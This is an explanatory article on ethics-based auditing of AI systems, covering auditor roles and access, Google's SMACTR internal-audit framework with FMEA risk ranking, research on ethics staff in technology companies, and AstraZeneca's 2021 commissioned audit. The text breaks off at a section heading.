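# Ethics-based auditing of AI systems: methods, roles and effects

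## What an ethics-based audit is and who takes part

An ethics-based audit is a structured examination of whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, acts in line with stated ethical principles. The auditor gathers evidence on how the system or organisation behaves and reports how closely that behaviour matches the principles. Companies, consulting firms, university researchers and journalists have audited AI software that recognises faces, ranks job applicants or helps to develop drugs.

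Ethics-based auditing addresses the difficulty developers have had in applying ethical guidelines. By 2019 more than 75 organisations, including governments, companies and universities, had published guidelines for ethical AI. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) note in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* that these guidelines differ in wording but largely converge on five principles: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy, justice and explicability, which means roughly that people can understand a decision and know who answers for it. In interviews cited in the paper, developers considered ethics important in principle but remote from the problems of their daily work. Interpreting the principles strictly tends to make a system too mechanical, while interpreting them loosely gives developers no guidance. Loose interpretation also allows abuses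 such as "ethics shopping", where an organisation picks principles from several sources to justify what it already does, and "ethics-washing", where it uses ethical language or procedures to look more responsible than it is.

### The definition and what it leaves open

Mökander and colleagues define ethics-based auditing as a structured process in which someone assesses whether an entity's present or past behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity can be a person, a unit of an organisation or a technical system. The auditee is the organisation whose system or practices the auditor examines, and the baseline is the set of principles, standards or rules the auditor uses to judge them.

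In an ethics-based audit, ethics supplies the baseline. The term does not mean an audit conducted in an ethical manner, or an ethical use of AI in accounting. The method is called a "post-compliance" mechanism because it also concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond what the law requires. In practice, ethics-based audits overlap with other kinds. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) places technical, legal and ethics-based audits on a continuum, because auditors who check legal compliance usually need technical tests, and a system that is unlawful or unreliable will seldom count as ethical.

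An ethics-based auditor does not decide which values are right. This matters for fairness, because some definitions of it conflict. Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and that 50 from A and 20 from B meet its requirements. A screening tool that passes all the qualified applicants and no others satisfies equality of opportunity, which requires that every qualified person have the same chance. But it passes 50% of group A and 20% of group B, which violates demographic parity, the requirement that both groups pass at the same rate. If the employer wants 35% from each group, the tool has to reject 15 qualified people from A and accept 15 unqualified people from B, which satisfies demographic parity but violates equality of opportunity.

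Mökander and colleagues leave the choice between such definitions to the organisation. The audit checks whether the organisation has communicated its choice openly, justified it publicly and kept to it. They acknowledge that an audit is not morally good in itself and cannot guarantee good outcomes. They also say the baseline should be coherent and justifiable, but their definition of an audit includes no test for either, so an organisation with poor principles could do well in an audit against them.

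An audit is easy to confuse with a code of conduct or a certificate. A code of conduct states what an organisation intends to do, whereas an audit centres on demonstrating that the organisation adheres to the baseline. A certificate is an official document, issued by an outside body, that attests to a status or level of achievement. An audit can provide the grounds for a certificate, but an organisation may also audit itself for purely internal purposes, without any certification.

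An impact assessment is harder to distinguish from an audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a more open-ended inquiry into the consequences of a deployment, usually by the deploying organisation, while an auditor compares a product's behaviour with clearly stated expectations. Yet Mökander and colleagues reviewed the existing frameworks for ethics-based auditing and found that most had converged on an eight-step impact-assessment procedure. The organisation describes the system's purpose; defines the standards for judging it; discloses the process, the data and the parties involved; assesses the effects on individuals, communities and the environment; weighs whether the benefits justify the use; determines how reliable, safe and transparent the system is; documents the results; and revisits the assessment periodically. On the 2021 definition, the second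 step makes this an audit, because without agreed standards the auditor has nothing to check consistency against.

### The four roles, and the people outside them

Mökander and colleagues distinguish four roles in ethics-based auditing. The organisation that designs or deploys the system is accountable for what the system does. Its management is responsible for achieving the organisation's goals, including adherence to its ethical values. The independent auditor reviews how well the organisation keeps to its principles. The regulator monitors organisations on behalf of the government and the people the system makes decisions about.

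The auditor's job is only to verify what the auditee claims about its processes and systems, and to make sure that there is enough documentation to answer a later inquiry from a public authority or an individual. Management remains responsible for finding and carrying out remedies. The auditor can be a government body, a contractor, an industry association or a special unit inside the organisation, provided that it works outside the regular chain of command. This separation reduces the risk of collusion and makes it clearer who is to blame for which failure. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers the term "evaluation" or "assurance" when a product team examines a system it built itself.

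Affected people, those about whom or for whom the system decides, have no role of their own in this scheme. They are often not the system's users. For example, a recruiter uses a screening tool, and the applicant it rejects may never learn that it exists. Mökander and colleagues recommend consulting a range of stakeholders and giving them a voice, but of the four roles, only the regulator acts for affected people. This is a weakness because the method is meant to address conduct beyond what the law requires. If an organisation breaks its own principles without breaking any rule, the regulator may have no grounds to intervene, and no one else in the scheme is responsible for representing the applicant.

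Raji and colleagues see a related fault in internal audits. Because these audits start from legal requirements and the company's chosen principles, they tend to reflect the concerns of regulators and customers. Their example is policing software. Its makers naturally focus on the police officers who buy and use it, but the residents those officers patrol may want something quite different from it.

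### What the auditor examines

Mökander and colleagues distinguish audits of functionality, code and impact. For a tool that screens job applicants, a functionality auditor would ask why the tool selects one applicant over another and why anyone wants such decisions made. A code auditor would read the source code. An impact auditor would find out who gets rejected, how often and with what consequences. Mökander and colleagues want all three in one procedure because a system's purpose can be objectionable even when its code is sound.

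Audits can also be divided in a second way, by the evidence they examine. A technical audit examines code, data or a model's outputs. A process audit examines an organisation's procedures, roles and documents, including who approved the system, what training staff received, how the developers assembled their data and what they do when something goes wrong. As Mökander points out, researchers can test outputs without the provider's approval, while a process audit can trace the source of a fault, such as an unrepresentative dataset or a careless testing routine. Output tests alone do not show how a fault arose, and a process audit without tests can show that a company has a procedure for detecting bias but not whether the product is biased.

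How much an auditor can learn depends on access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which means submitting inputs they choose and observing the outputs without seeing the system's inner workings. This evidence is attributable to the system itself, exposes no trade secrets and remains comparable when the developer changes the underlying technique. Cen and Alur note that it does not show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Diakopoulos adds that access to a language model's internal parameters helps an auditor who wants to know whether further training could undo the model's safeguards. What an auditor can learn also depends on when the audit takes place. An audit before release can catch a danger early but has to rely on anticipated uses, whereas after release the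 auditor can study what the system did. An audit of ordinary length will miss some effects on society because they appear only over years.

### How the auditor stands to the auditee

In an internal audit, the auditee examines its own system through a unit separate from the team that built it. In a commissioned audit, the auditee hires an outside firm, as the drug company AstraZeneca did in 2021. In a cooperative audit, the auditee agrees to give outside researchers access, and the researchers keep the right to publish. An uninvited audit goes ahead without the auditee's consent or help. A mandated audit is required by law.

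A mandate can be combined with several of the other arrangements, because laws differ in who must do the work. In Cen and Alur's list of laws, the European Union's data protection regulation leaves impact assessments to the organisation that processes the data. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to have an independent audit every year, and the same auditor may not serve for more than ten consecutive years. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly audit of hiring software by an independent auditor. Cen and Alur class this auditor as external, meaning an outsider whom the organisation hires.

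Uninvited audits have a different origin, the "audit studies" that social scientists have run since the 1950s. In these field experiments, researchers vary one characteristic of otherwise similar people and record how others respond. Mökander recounts a well-known case from 2004 in which two economists answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than similar ones with black-sounding names. Researchers can test software the same way, with the system in the employer's place. Such audits are often adversarial, in that the researchers hope to expose a harm, while audits by agreement usually aim to provide assurance.

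Not everyone counts work by outsiders as auditing. Raji and colleagues credit journalists, academics and non-profit organisations with some of the most important findings about AI systems, but note that their work is not conventionally considered auditing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) follows this convention and makes formal access a condition. Cen and Alur include journalists and non-profits among auditors. The broader usage seems more sensible here, since an outsider who tests a system against a stated norm does what the 2021 definition describes, with or without permission.

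Authors use the label "third-party" in conflicting ways. Cen and Alur define a third-party auditor as someone the audited organisation has not hired. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) likewise excludes anyone with a contract with the developer and classes consulting firms as "second-party". Raji and colleagues, by contrast, give as an example of a third-party audit a non-profit's assessment of Facebook's effects in Myanmar, although Facebook itself had engaged the non-profit. They warn, however, that the terms are unsettled. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) calls the firm that AstraZeneca contracted an "independent third party". In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), the second party can even be another team in the same company.

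The newest work has not resolved this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want third-party auditors of the most capable AI systems to be free of commercial influence, but they also describe payment by the auditee as a current problem and call for alternatives urgently. When a company announces a "third-party audit", readers therefore know only that someone outside the company took part. They need other sources to learn who chose and paid the auditor and who could withhold the findings.

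### Seven criteria for a good audit

Mökander and colleagues propose that an ethics-based audit should be:

1. Holistic. The auditor treats the system as part of a larger arrangement of people, rules and machines, since most serious failures stem from faulty requirements and few from coding errors.
2. Traceable. The organisation assigns responsibilities and documents its decisions so that others can follow them up. This does not oblige it to publish everything, which could expose private data or trade secrets.
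3. Accountable. The audit helps to link unethical conduct to proportionate sanctions.
4. Strategic. Policies, business strategy and staff incentives agree with the ethical values, so that doing the right thing is also the easy thing.
5. Dialectic. Auditing is a constructive, collaborative process, in which the auditor makes sure that people ask the right questions and answer them adequately.
6. Continuous. The auditor monitors and evaluates the system's effects over time, because both the system and its surroundings change.
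7. Driving re-design. The findings feed into the next version of the system.

*Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) had published a shorter list of five criteria a few months earlier. The longer list adds traceability and accountability. It draws on a review of 122 articles and reports, together with 18 existing frameworks and tools, which provide a broad base of opinion and design experience. However, its authors did not compare audits that met the criteria with audits that did not, so the list is a reasoned proposal rather than a finding about what works. They call the criteria aspirational and doubt that any audit will satisfy all of them at once.

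The fifth criterion is also in tension with independence, since an auditor who develops methods with the system's owners may become too lenient with them. The authors acknowledge this risk and suggest that both sides should lose their licences if the system fails. This would require a licensing system for both auditors and AI systems.

### Precedents in business

Much of this vocabulary comes from financial auditing. According to Mökander, the word "audit" derives from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and the modern practice dates from 1844, when a British law required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Shareholders needed a way to hold professional managers to account, and independent auditors provided it. For more than a century, auditors mainly checked past transactions against a baseline. In the 1980s a risk-based approach spread, in which auditors also examine an organisation's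 processes and advise on what might go wrong. Audits of business ethics are a closer precedent, but a less encouraging one. Companies now commission reviews of their environmental, social and governance record, which cover topics as varied as global warming, labour practices and executive pay. Raji and colleagues compare this breadth to that of "AI ethics" and warn that a certificate risks becoming "cheap talk" when it is unclear what the auditor is examining. They also point to auditors selected and paid by the company they audit, and to findings kept secret by nondisclosure agreements. Investors have money at stake in a correct balance sheet and the power to demand one, but it is less clear who would insist on a rigorous audit of a company's voluntary principles.

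### Checking against criteria and reasoning together

The shift in financial auditing has a counterpart in AI. *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards*, an April 2021 blog post by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, divides the ways of gaining confidence in an AI system into two types. Compliance assurance compares a system with existing standards, as in certification and audits of accounts. Risk assurance asks open-ended questions about how a system works to identify and assess possible harms, as in impact assessments and deliberate attempts to make a system fail. Compliance assurance requires independent outsiders. They can also contribute expertise to risk assurance, but independence is optional there because the work depends on judgement and close knowledge of the context. CDEI complained that people used the word "audit" loosely for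 both types. The word's meaning is still not settled. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for examining outcomes and "assurance" for examining the processes behind them as well.

The distinction leaves open what a company should do, and two papers from 2022 that apply it to AstraZeneca give different advice, though they share two authors. In the case study of the audit, Mökander and Floridi recommend using the same compliance checks across the company but letting each business area examine risk in its own way. In *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022) argue that a multinational often cannot hold all its parts to the same substantive standards, because regulations vary by country and sector. They would make the risk audits common to all parts of the company and let local managers justify their own choices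 within them.

Audits also differ in how the auditor and auditee deal with each other. In a compliance-oriented review, the reviewer checks a system or organisation against fixed criteria and reports whether it meets them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* argues that an effective external audit must end in a determination, such as pass or fail, so that others can act on it. Cen and Alur show that the check can be made more exact by treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, for instance that a hiring tool selects from two groups at the same rate, then collects outputs and rejects the presumption only if such outputs would be very unlikely under it. Whoever disputes the presumption therefore bears the burden of proof, and the threshold for "very unlikely" determines how often the auditor will wrongly fault a system that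 complies.

In a dialogic review, auditors, developers and sometimes affected people reason together through open questions, such as whether an employer should rank applicants by how long they are likely to stay and what explanation a rejected applicant deserves. A table of criteria can't answer these questions, and the participants may end with reasons, a record of disagreement or a changed design instead of a verdict. The idea comes from Mökander and Floridi's remark in their 2021 commentary that ethics provides "a playbook" rather than an answer sheet, so the auditor's role is to ensure that people have asked the right questions. Dialogic review is narrower than risk assurance, which a single expert could carry out alone.

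The 2021 scheme contains both styles. It defines auditing in terms of consistency with a baseline, which describes a compliance-oriented review, while its fifth criterion describes a dialogic one. Mökander and colleagues expect the same auditor to verify the auditee's claims while remaining independent and to work out with the auditee which questions to ask.

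## An internal audit: the framework developed at Google

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a detailed procedure for internal auditors of AI, who work for the organization they audit. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. The ninth, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include Google. She later led the work on *Outsider Oversight*.

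The framework is called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact here is a document or record. An audit team of company employees follows a product through development and, before release, checks it against the ethical principles the company has declared. "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" describes the work as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and argues that it should slow development down.

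Much of the procedure comes from older industries. US law requires makers of medical devices to document each design step, review and test, and to keep the evidence in a "design history file". Aerospace engineers use checklists and search designs systematically for possible failures. Internal auditors in finance usually have unrestricted access to a company's records and staff.

The procedure begins after someone has decided to hold an audit. Raji and colleagues do not cover how to choose which systems to audit, though they consider that choice equally important. A company could therefore follow every stage correctly and still audit only its harmless products.

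### The five stages

The paper illustrates the stages with an imaginary consulting firm, Company X, which has adopted five principles: transparency, fairness, safety, responsibility and privacy. One imaginary client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., runs photo booths and wants software that takes the picture when the customer smiles. The other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm. The product team supplies its project proposal and confirms which principles apply. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which describes how the system might change people's lives and how severe the harm could be. The worst outcome for the photo booth is a customer who feels excluded or dissatisfied, while for the screening tool it is a child's death or the needless break-up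 of a family. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. The auditors hardly examine the system itself at this stage, but they use the two documents to decide where to look for problems.

During the mapping stage, the auditors draw up a map of everyone involved, a list of contacts and an overview of the system, and they review any records of earlier versions. They also interview engineers and managers, since a series of individually sensible decisions can add up to a harmful product. Interviews can also reveal value judgements hidden in technical settings. For example, if the screening tool is set to flag more families, it will usually miss fewer abused children but wrongly accuse more parents, so an engineer choosing the setting has to decide how to weigh those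 harms. The auditors also begin ranking possible failures, and the ranking determines what they will test.

During artifact collection, the product team hands over its documentation. This should include a "model card", which describes how a model was built, what it is for and how well it works for different groups, and a "datasheet", which describes how the training data was created. The auditors compare the documents with a checklist to decide whether the audit can proceed and where tests are most needed. If something is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or require the product team to do so. In the photo booth example, the model card lists the risk that someone will treat a smile as proof of happiness. The datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under.

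The auditors carry out most of their own tests in the fourth stage. They try to confuse the smile detector with specially chosen images. For the screening tool, they make up a range of profiles and vary details that correlate with race or income, to see whether the tool has learned a bias. They enter the findings in an ethical risk analysis chart, which rates each risk as high, mid or low by its likelihood and severity. In the example, the smile detector works less well for some under-represented groups, which puts the fairness principle at risk. Both products endanger privacy, because one processes faces and the other data about children. The company can use the chart to decide which problems to address first.

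In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles and complete the risk analysis. They work with the engineers to write a plan for reducing the risks. They also assemble all the earlier documents into a design history file and summarise it in a final report, which informs the decision about release. Company X could release the photo booth after retraining the model on more varied faces, turning the smile trigger off by default, and explaining how it handles the images. The screening tool is a harder case, and the company might suspend or cancel it.

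If the smile detector works better for some groups than for others, the framework does not specify how small the gap has to be before release. Raji and colleagues suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering, but they do not offer any, so two companies could complete all five stages, find the same gap and make opposite decisions.

### Ranking the risks

Failures are ranked using failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) describe in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. Analysts list a product's functions and identify how each could fail, why, and with what effect. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, then multiply the scores to get a "risk priority number". Rismani and colleagues describe the detection score as rising with the chance of detection, but engineers normally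 give higher scores to failures that are harder to notice, because otherwise the most easily detected failures would seem the most urgent.

The table applies the normal scale to the photo booth. All the numbers are invented.

| Possible failure | Severity | Likelihood | Severity × likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera ignores a customer whose smile is unlike those in the training data | 5 | 8 | 40 | 4 | 160 |
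| The booth keeps face images without consent | 8 | 3 | 24 | 9 | 216 |
| The camera fires when nobody is smiling | 2 | 9 | 18 | 1 | 18 |

The camera that ignores some customers ranks first on severity and likelihood, the two factors in the ethical risk analysis chart. Adding detection as a third factor moves the stored images to the top, because customers cannot see what the booth keeps. The auditors would leave the misfiring camera until last in both rankings.

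Multiplying scores can also give a rare disaster too low a priority. Suppose the auditors of the screening tool give a fatal error 10 for severity and 1 for likelihood. The product, 10, is lower than the 18 for a camera that fires too often. But Raji and colleagues warn that rare errors accumulate with use. If the chance of a fatal error is 1 in 100,000 for each case, the chance of at least one in 100,000 independent cases is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63%. A company that uses FMEA for high-stakes systems would be wise to review the gravest harms separately, whatever their score.

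FMEA is also limited because it looks for parts that fail. Rismani and colleagues compare it with system theoretic process analysis, in which analysts model how the people and machines in a system control one another and ask which actions would be unsafe. This method can reveal harms that arise even when every part works as intended. For instance, a screening tool might give reasonably accurate scores, but overworked staff might stop questioning them.

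There is little evidence on how well FMEA works for ethical risks. In 2020, Raji and colleagues knew of no case in which it had been applied to the ethical risks of a large AI product. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies and concluded that FMEA and a second method could give ethical risk assessment a useful structure. But the interviewees had no expertise in safety engineering, and they gave only first impressions. They heard about each method for roughly five minutes and discussed it for ten, without trying it out. They also pointed out that the result depends on who takes part, a problem that no scoring system removes. One product manager remarked that sociologists tend to think about harms, while engineers think about failures.

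### What insiders gain and what they give up

One of Raji and colleagues' two main arguments for internal audits is that employees, unlike most outsiders, can examine the training data and unfinished versions of the model, and can ask the engineers why they made a particular choice. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social media platform X based on only part of its code, shows what outsiders miss. The researchers kept an inventory of the dead ends they met, which they compare to what the mapping and artifact collection stages would produce if the auditors could not consult engineers or see undisclosed settings.

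The other argument is that employees can audit a product before its release, so their findings can change the design or persuade the company to abandon the project before anyone is hurt.

Internal auditing sacrifices some independence. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and that their audits could become exercises in reputation management. The company chooses the principles, pays the auditors, receives their report and decides what to do about it. External auditors hired by the company also depend on it for their fee, but not for their careers. In aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals, internal audits are part of a wider system of checks, but the AI industry had no comparable system when the paper appeared.

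*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* adds that auditors who do the testing themselves may be too involved to judge how rigorous their tests were. This concern applies to SMACTR, in which the same team chooses the tests, runs them, rates the results and may write some of the missing documentation. Both papers recommend that outside auditors use the internal documents as evidence, which could correct for this problem. However, none of the five stages requires the company to show the documents to anyone outside.

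### How ethics staff fare inside companies

Whether access is worth the loss of independence depends partly on what happens when employees raise a problem. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and observed about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars. They call the workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because the workers had no formal authority and had to win colleagues over one at a time. Andrew Smart of Google Research, a co-author, was also one of the 2020 framework's two lead authors.

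Most colleagues were friendly, but the way companies were organised hindered ethics work. Managers prioritised launch dates, and product teams often asked for an ethics review only when a model was nearly finished. Companies rewarded measurable gains in revenue or use, while the benefits of preventing harm were hard to quantify. Engineers who received a fairness toolkit asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer. The 2020 framework leaves the same gap. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the work depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

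The interviewees also described personal risks, which they thought were greater for people from marginalised groups. One man left his company because he expected to discover a serious problem around a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Many of the people the researchers approached refused to take part, some because of nondisclosure agreements, so the interviews may not be representative. Separately, the researchers asked ten product managers at large companies about their employers' responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team.

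Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru as evidence of the risk. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who both co-wrote the SMACTR paper, led Google's Ethical AI team together. Gebru left in December 2020 during a dispute with managers over a research paper that raised ethical concerns about some of Google's AI systems. She said that Google had fired her, while Google insisted that she had resigned (Fortune, 2021). In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, citing violations of its code of conduct, according to VentureBeat. KTVZ's *Google is trying to end the controversy over its Ethical AI team* reports that the company had just placed ten teams working on AI ethics, fairness and accessibility, including Ethical AI, under a different executive, Marian Croak. Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Mitchell, resigned that April, according to Fortune. Although the dispute concerned a research paper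 rather than an audit finding, it shows how exposed internal critics are when their employer controls both their jobs and the structure of their team.

One possible remedy is to make ethics reviews a formal part of product development. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, studied how far this had gone by interviewing 26 ethics professionals from eight companies between February and July 2023. The more advanced companies had fixed release procedures, with several checkpoints, named reviewers and required documents. Some had added the ethics review to existing reviews of privacy and security, so product teams expected it and had to consider possible harms in advance.

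These procedures gave ethics staff more influence, but product managers usually kept the final say. At a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures, one scientist had three months to work on a major product before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Staff found it much easier to measure a problem than to get it fixed. They succeeded most often when they could present the problem as a legal risk, a product flaw or a public relations crisis. One manager said there was virtually no way to get fairness work done if the problem posed no near-term legal risk and the work seriously hurt product goals. Ahlawat and colleagues call the outcome "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company can release.

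Their interviews also weaken both arguments for internal audits, that employees have access to the system and that faults they find early can be corrected. Some ethics staff could not find adequate documentation, because the original developers had left or nobody understood the whole model. One participant's team could not get access to the version of a system that matched what customers used, and had to collect its outputs with custom scripts, much as an outsider would. Others reported that people inside the company knew before release about certain faults in generative AI products, which later made the news, but the company had not made them a priority.

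Another approach is to involve developers in deciding what to do. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) reports a test of this at a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. In November 2025, seven developers and a product owner attended a 90-minute workshop on 14 requirements drawn from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. These requirements were legal rather than ethical, although the company's products were not in the Act's high-risk category and it was preparing before it needed to. The participants described their current practice, suggested actions and ranked them by impact and effort.

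The researchers found that some requirements matched what the developers already wanted, such as a log that would help them trace customers' errors. The company already met others, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The developers saw the remaining requirements as paperwork for auditors. Over the next eight weeks, the researchers followed one action for each of the three kinds of requirement. Setting up the log took about 32 hours of staff time, and the log soon proved useful for customer support. Checking and recording the AI notices took two hours. Drawing diagrams of the system took eight hours, and the developers thought they had negligible value beyond compliance.

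This could be a problem for SMACTR, which relies heavily on documents. The participants rated technical documentation and formal risk management as high in effort and low in impact, even though an auditor could do little without them. However, two participants wrote afterwards that they had begun to see regulation as a possible source of improvements, and four preferred to decide on new requirements jointly with the governance officer. The evidence comes from only one workshop at one willing company, without a comparison group. Participants put their names on the surveys and spoke in front of colleagues, so some may have held back criticism. Seven of the eight still agreed after the workshop that governance competed with product quality for time and resources.

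The broader literature is consistent with this. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. The more recent studies describe more specialised jobs, routine fairness tests and internal rules than the early ones, but more than 120 of the 161 report that companies often give ethics work a lower priority than other AI development. Interviews were used in 106 of the studies and controlled experiments in only two, so there is plenty of evidence about the obstacles that staff perceive but very little about which internal procedures make products less harmful.

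No published study appears to have measured what SMACTR changed, at Google or anywhere else. Raji and colleagues demonstrated it on imaginary clients, and their paper does not report an audit of a real product. A useful evaluation would compare similar products with and without such an audit, and record which faults the auditors found, which ones the company fixed and what happened after release, but companies hold most of the records this would require.

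## A commissioned audit: AstraZeneca, 2021

In late 2021 the drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside firm to audit how it governed its use of AI. Mökander and Floridi, both at Oxford University, followed the preparations and the audit from inside the company. Unlike the paper on Google's framework, their case study describes an audit at a real company and what it cost.

AstraZeneca, a drug company based in Cambridge, UK, had more than 76,000 employees at the time. It used AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects by severity. Mistakes in such systems could harm patients, but so could delays in using them. For example, the company trains AI to detect patterns in how patients respond to treatment, which helps it find out whether a drug is dangerous. Too much paperwork could delay these systems, so it is often not obvious whether more or less oversight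 would be safer.

### From principles to an audit

In November 2020 AstraZeneca's board published ethical principles for data and AI. Under these principles, the company's use of AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". The sustainability team led the drafting, which took more than six months and involved executives, developers and outside experts. The company hoped the principles would guide employees, strengthen its brand and prepare it for new laws.

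AstraZeneca's business areas operate independently, and the company let each one govern AI in its own way within the principles. Four company-wide measures supported this approach. The first was a compliance document that turned each principle into more specific commitments. Under fairness, the company promises to try to use robust, inclusive datasets and to treat people and communities fairly and equitably. An auditor can investigate the commitment on datasets by asking where the data came from. The commitment to fair treatment mostly repeats the principle and does not settle which of the conflicting definitions of fairness applies.

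The second measure was the Responsible AI Playbook, an online guide to developing, testing and deploying AI that also summarises the regulations for different uses. Third, the company set up an "AI resolution board" to review high-risk uses, and an internal advisory service to give ethical guidance, help teams apply the principles and monitor how they governed their projects. The fourth measure was the audit.

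### What the auditors examined

AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the audit, and an outside firm carried it out in the last quarter of 2021. Mökander and Floridi describe the firm as "a leading professional services firm" but do not name it, because of a nondisclosure agreement.

The firm carried out a governance audit of the company's overall structures and procedures for AI, and in-depth audits of particular projects that developed or used AI. The auditors wanted to know whether the procedures were sound and complete, and whether the different parts of the company followed them. They had the same objective in every business area but varied their methods because the areas were organised differently.

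The auditors interviewed key decision-makers and read a sample of documents. They did not review source code, datasets or model outputs in any detail, and they ran no technical tests. Some employees found this odd. One said the discussion was only about basic assumptions and complete documentation, and added, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The audit roughly covered the mapping and artifact collection stages of the Google framework, but left out the testing.

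Mökander and Floridi argue that outside experts can correct for the confirmation bias that may lead internal auditors to overlook serious flaws. But the firm's independence was limited. AstraZeneca wrote the principles, paid the firm, helped to choose the projects and received the results, which were meant for its own decision-makers. The case study does not include the firm's conclusions about how well AstraZeneca kept to its principles, so the public cannot tell whether it did.

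### What it cost

The audit took 14 weeks. In a companion article, Mökander and colleagues estimate that AstraZeneca's employees spent about 2,000 hours on it. That is equivalent to three or four people working full time for the length of the audit. AstraZeneca also paid the firm a fee, which the article does not give. Separately, about four full-time staff coordinated the introduction of AI governance during 2020 and 2021, and many other employees gave some of their time.

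These are modest sums for a company with a turnover of $26 billion. But Mökander and Floridi call the audit "relatively light-touch", and tests of individual systems would have raised the cost. A small company would also find it harder to spare the staff.

They compare the cost with a European Commission estimate for certifying an AI system under the EU's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. The Commission estimated an average of €16,800 to €23,000, or 10–14% of the cost of developing the system. Critics thought this too low. The comparison is of limited use in any case, because the Commission's figure is for one system and AstraZeneca's is for a company's procedures and a selection of projects.

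Mökander and Floridi also suggest that audits can pay for themselves by catching problems early. They cite a finding that a software bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix in the testing phase than in the design phase. This is a weak argument for an audit like AstraZeneca's, in which nobody looked for bugs. The case study also records no savings.

### The researchers and their sponsor

The study lasted 12 months. The researchers joined weekly online meetings and read working documents. They watched employees prepare for the audit and then answer the auditors' questions. They also interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, some more than once, and found new interviewees through earlier ones. They took notes instead of recording the interviews to make people feel comfortable.

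AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, and the researchers gained their access through the same relationship. Mökander and Floridi disclose this and acknowledge that researchers in such a position may feel pressure to produce findings the company wants to hear. The university administered and paid the studentship, so Mökander received no money directly from AstraZeneca. The researchers also told everyone involved that they would be constructively critical, and they checked what employees told them against other sources.

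The researchers' ties to the company went beyond funding. Three AstraZeneca employees co-wrote the companion article, in which Mökander and colleagues say that as a team they "helped guide and coordinate" the introduction of AI governance at the company. In his 2023 doctoral thesis, Mökander thanks the same three people for insights and access over three years. They came from the company's R&D Data Office, which had developed the playbook. The researchers therefore depended on people who had a stake in the programme's success. Their favourable judgements deserve more caution than the difficulties they report, which are probably the most reliable part of the study because the company had little reason to invent them.

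### Deciding what counts as AI

Before applying the principles, AstraZeneca had to decide which of its systems they covered. Internal audit staff warned that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed. Some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would burden well-established methods with unnecessary checks. "We are not doing any AI projects," one manager objected, explaining that the work was large-scale analytics using standard statistical techniques. According to Mökander and colleagues, the company spent "countless meetings" on the question.

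AstraZeneca settled on a list of examples to show which systems its rules cover. The playbook describes the capabilities that bring a system under the rules, such as imitating cognitive tasks, and gives examples of both covered and exempt systems. An ordinary statistical test during data analysis is exempt, but an automated test that helps decide which patients go into which arm of a clinical trial is covered, because the decision affects people. The company rates each covered system as low, medium or high risk, based on the kinds of risk it poses and how much it decides without human judgement. Higher-rated systems need more oversight.

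The examples helped managers classify their own systems, but they did not give the company a complete inventory of its AI. The auditors therefore had to rely on the business areas to identify and select projects for the in-depth audits. This is a serious weakness, because auditors cannot draw a random sample without an inventory. If a company has 200 AI systems and its managers put forward ten, the auditors may report accurately on those ten but learn nothing about the other 190. The result can be misleading even if nobody is hiding anything. The manager who believed that his or her team had no AI projects, for example, would presumably have put none forward.

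### Different ideas of risk

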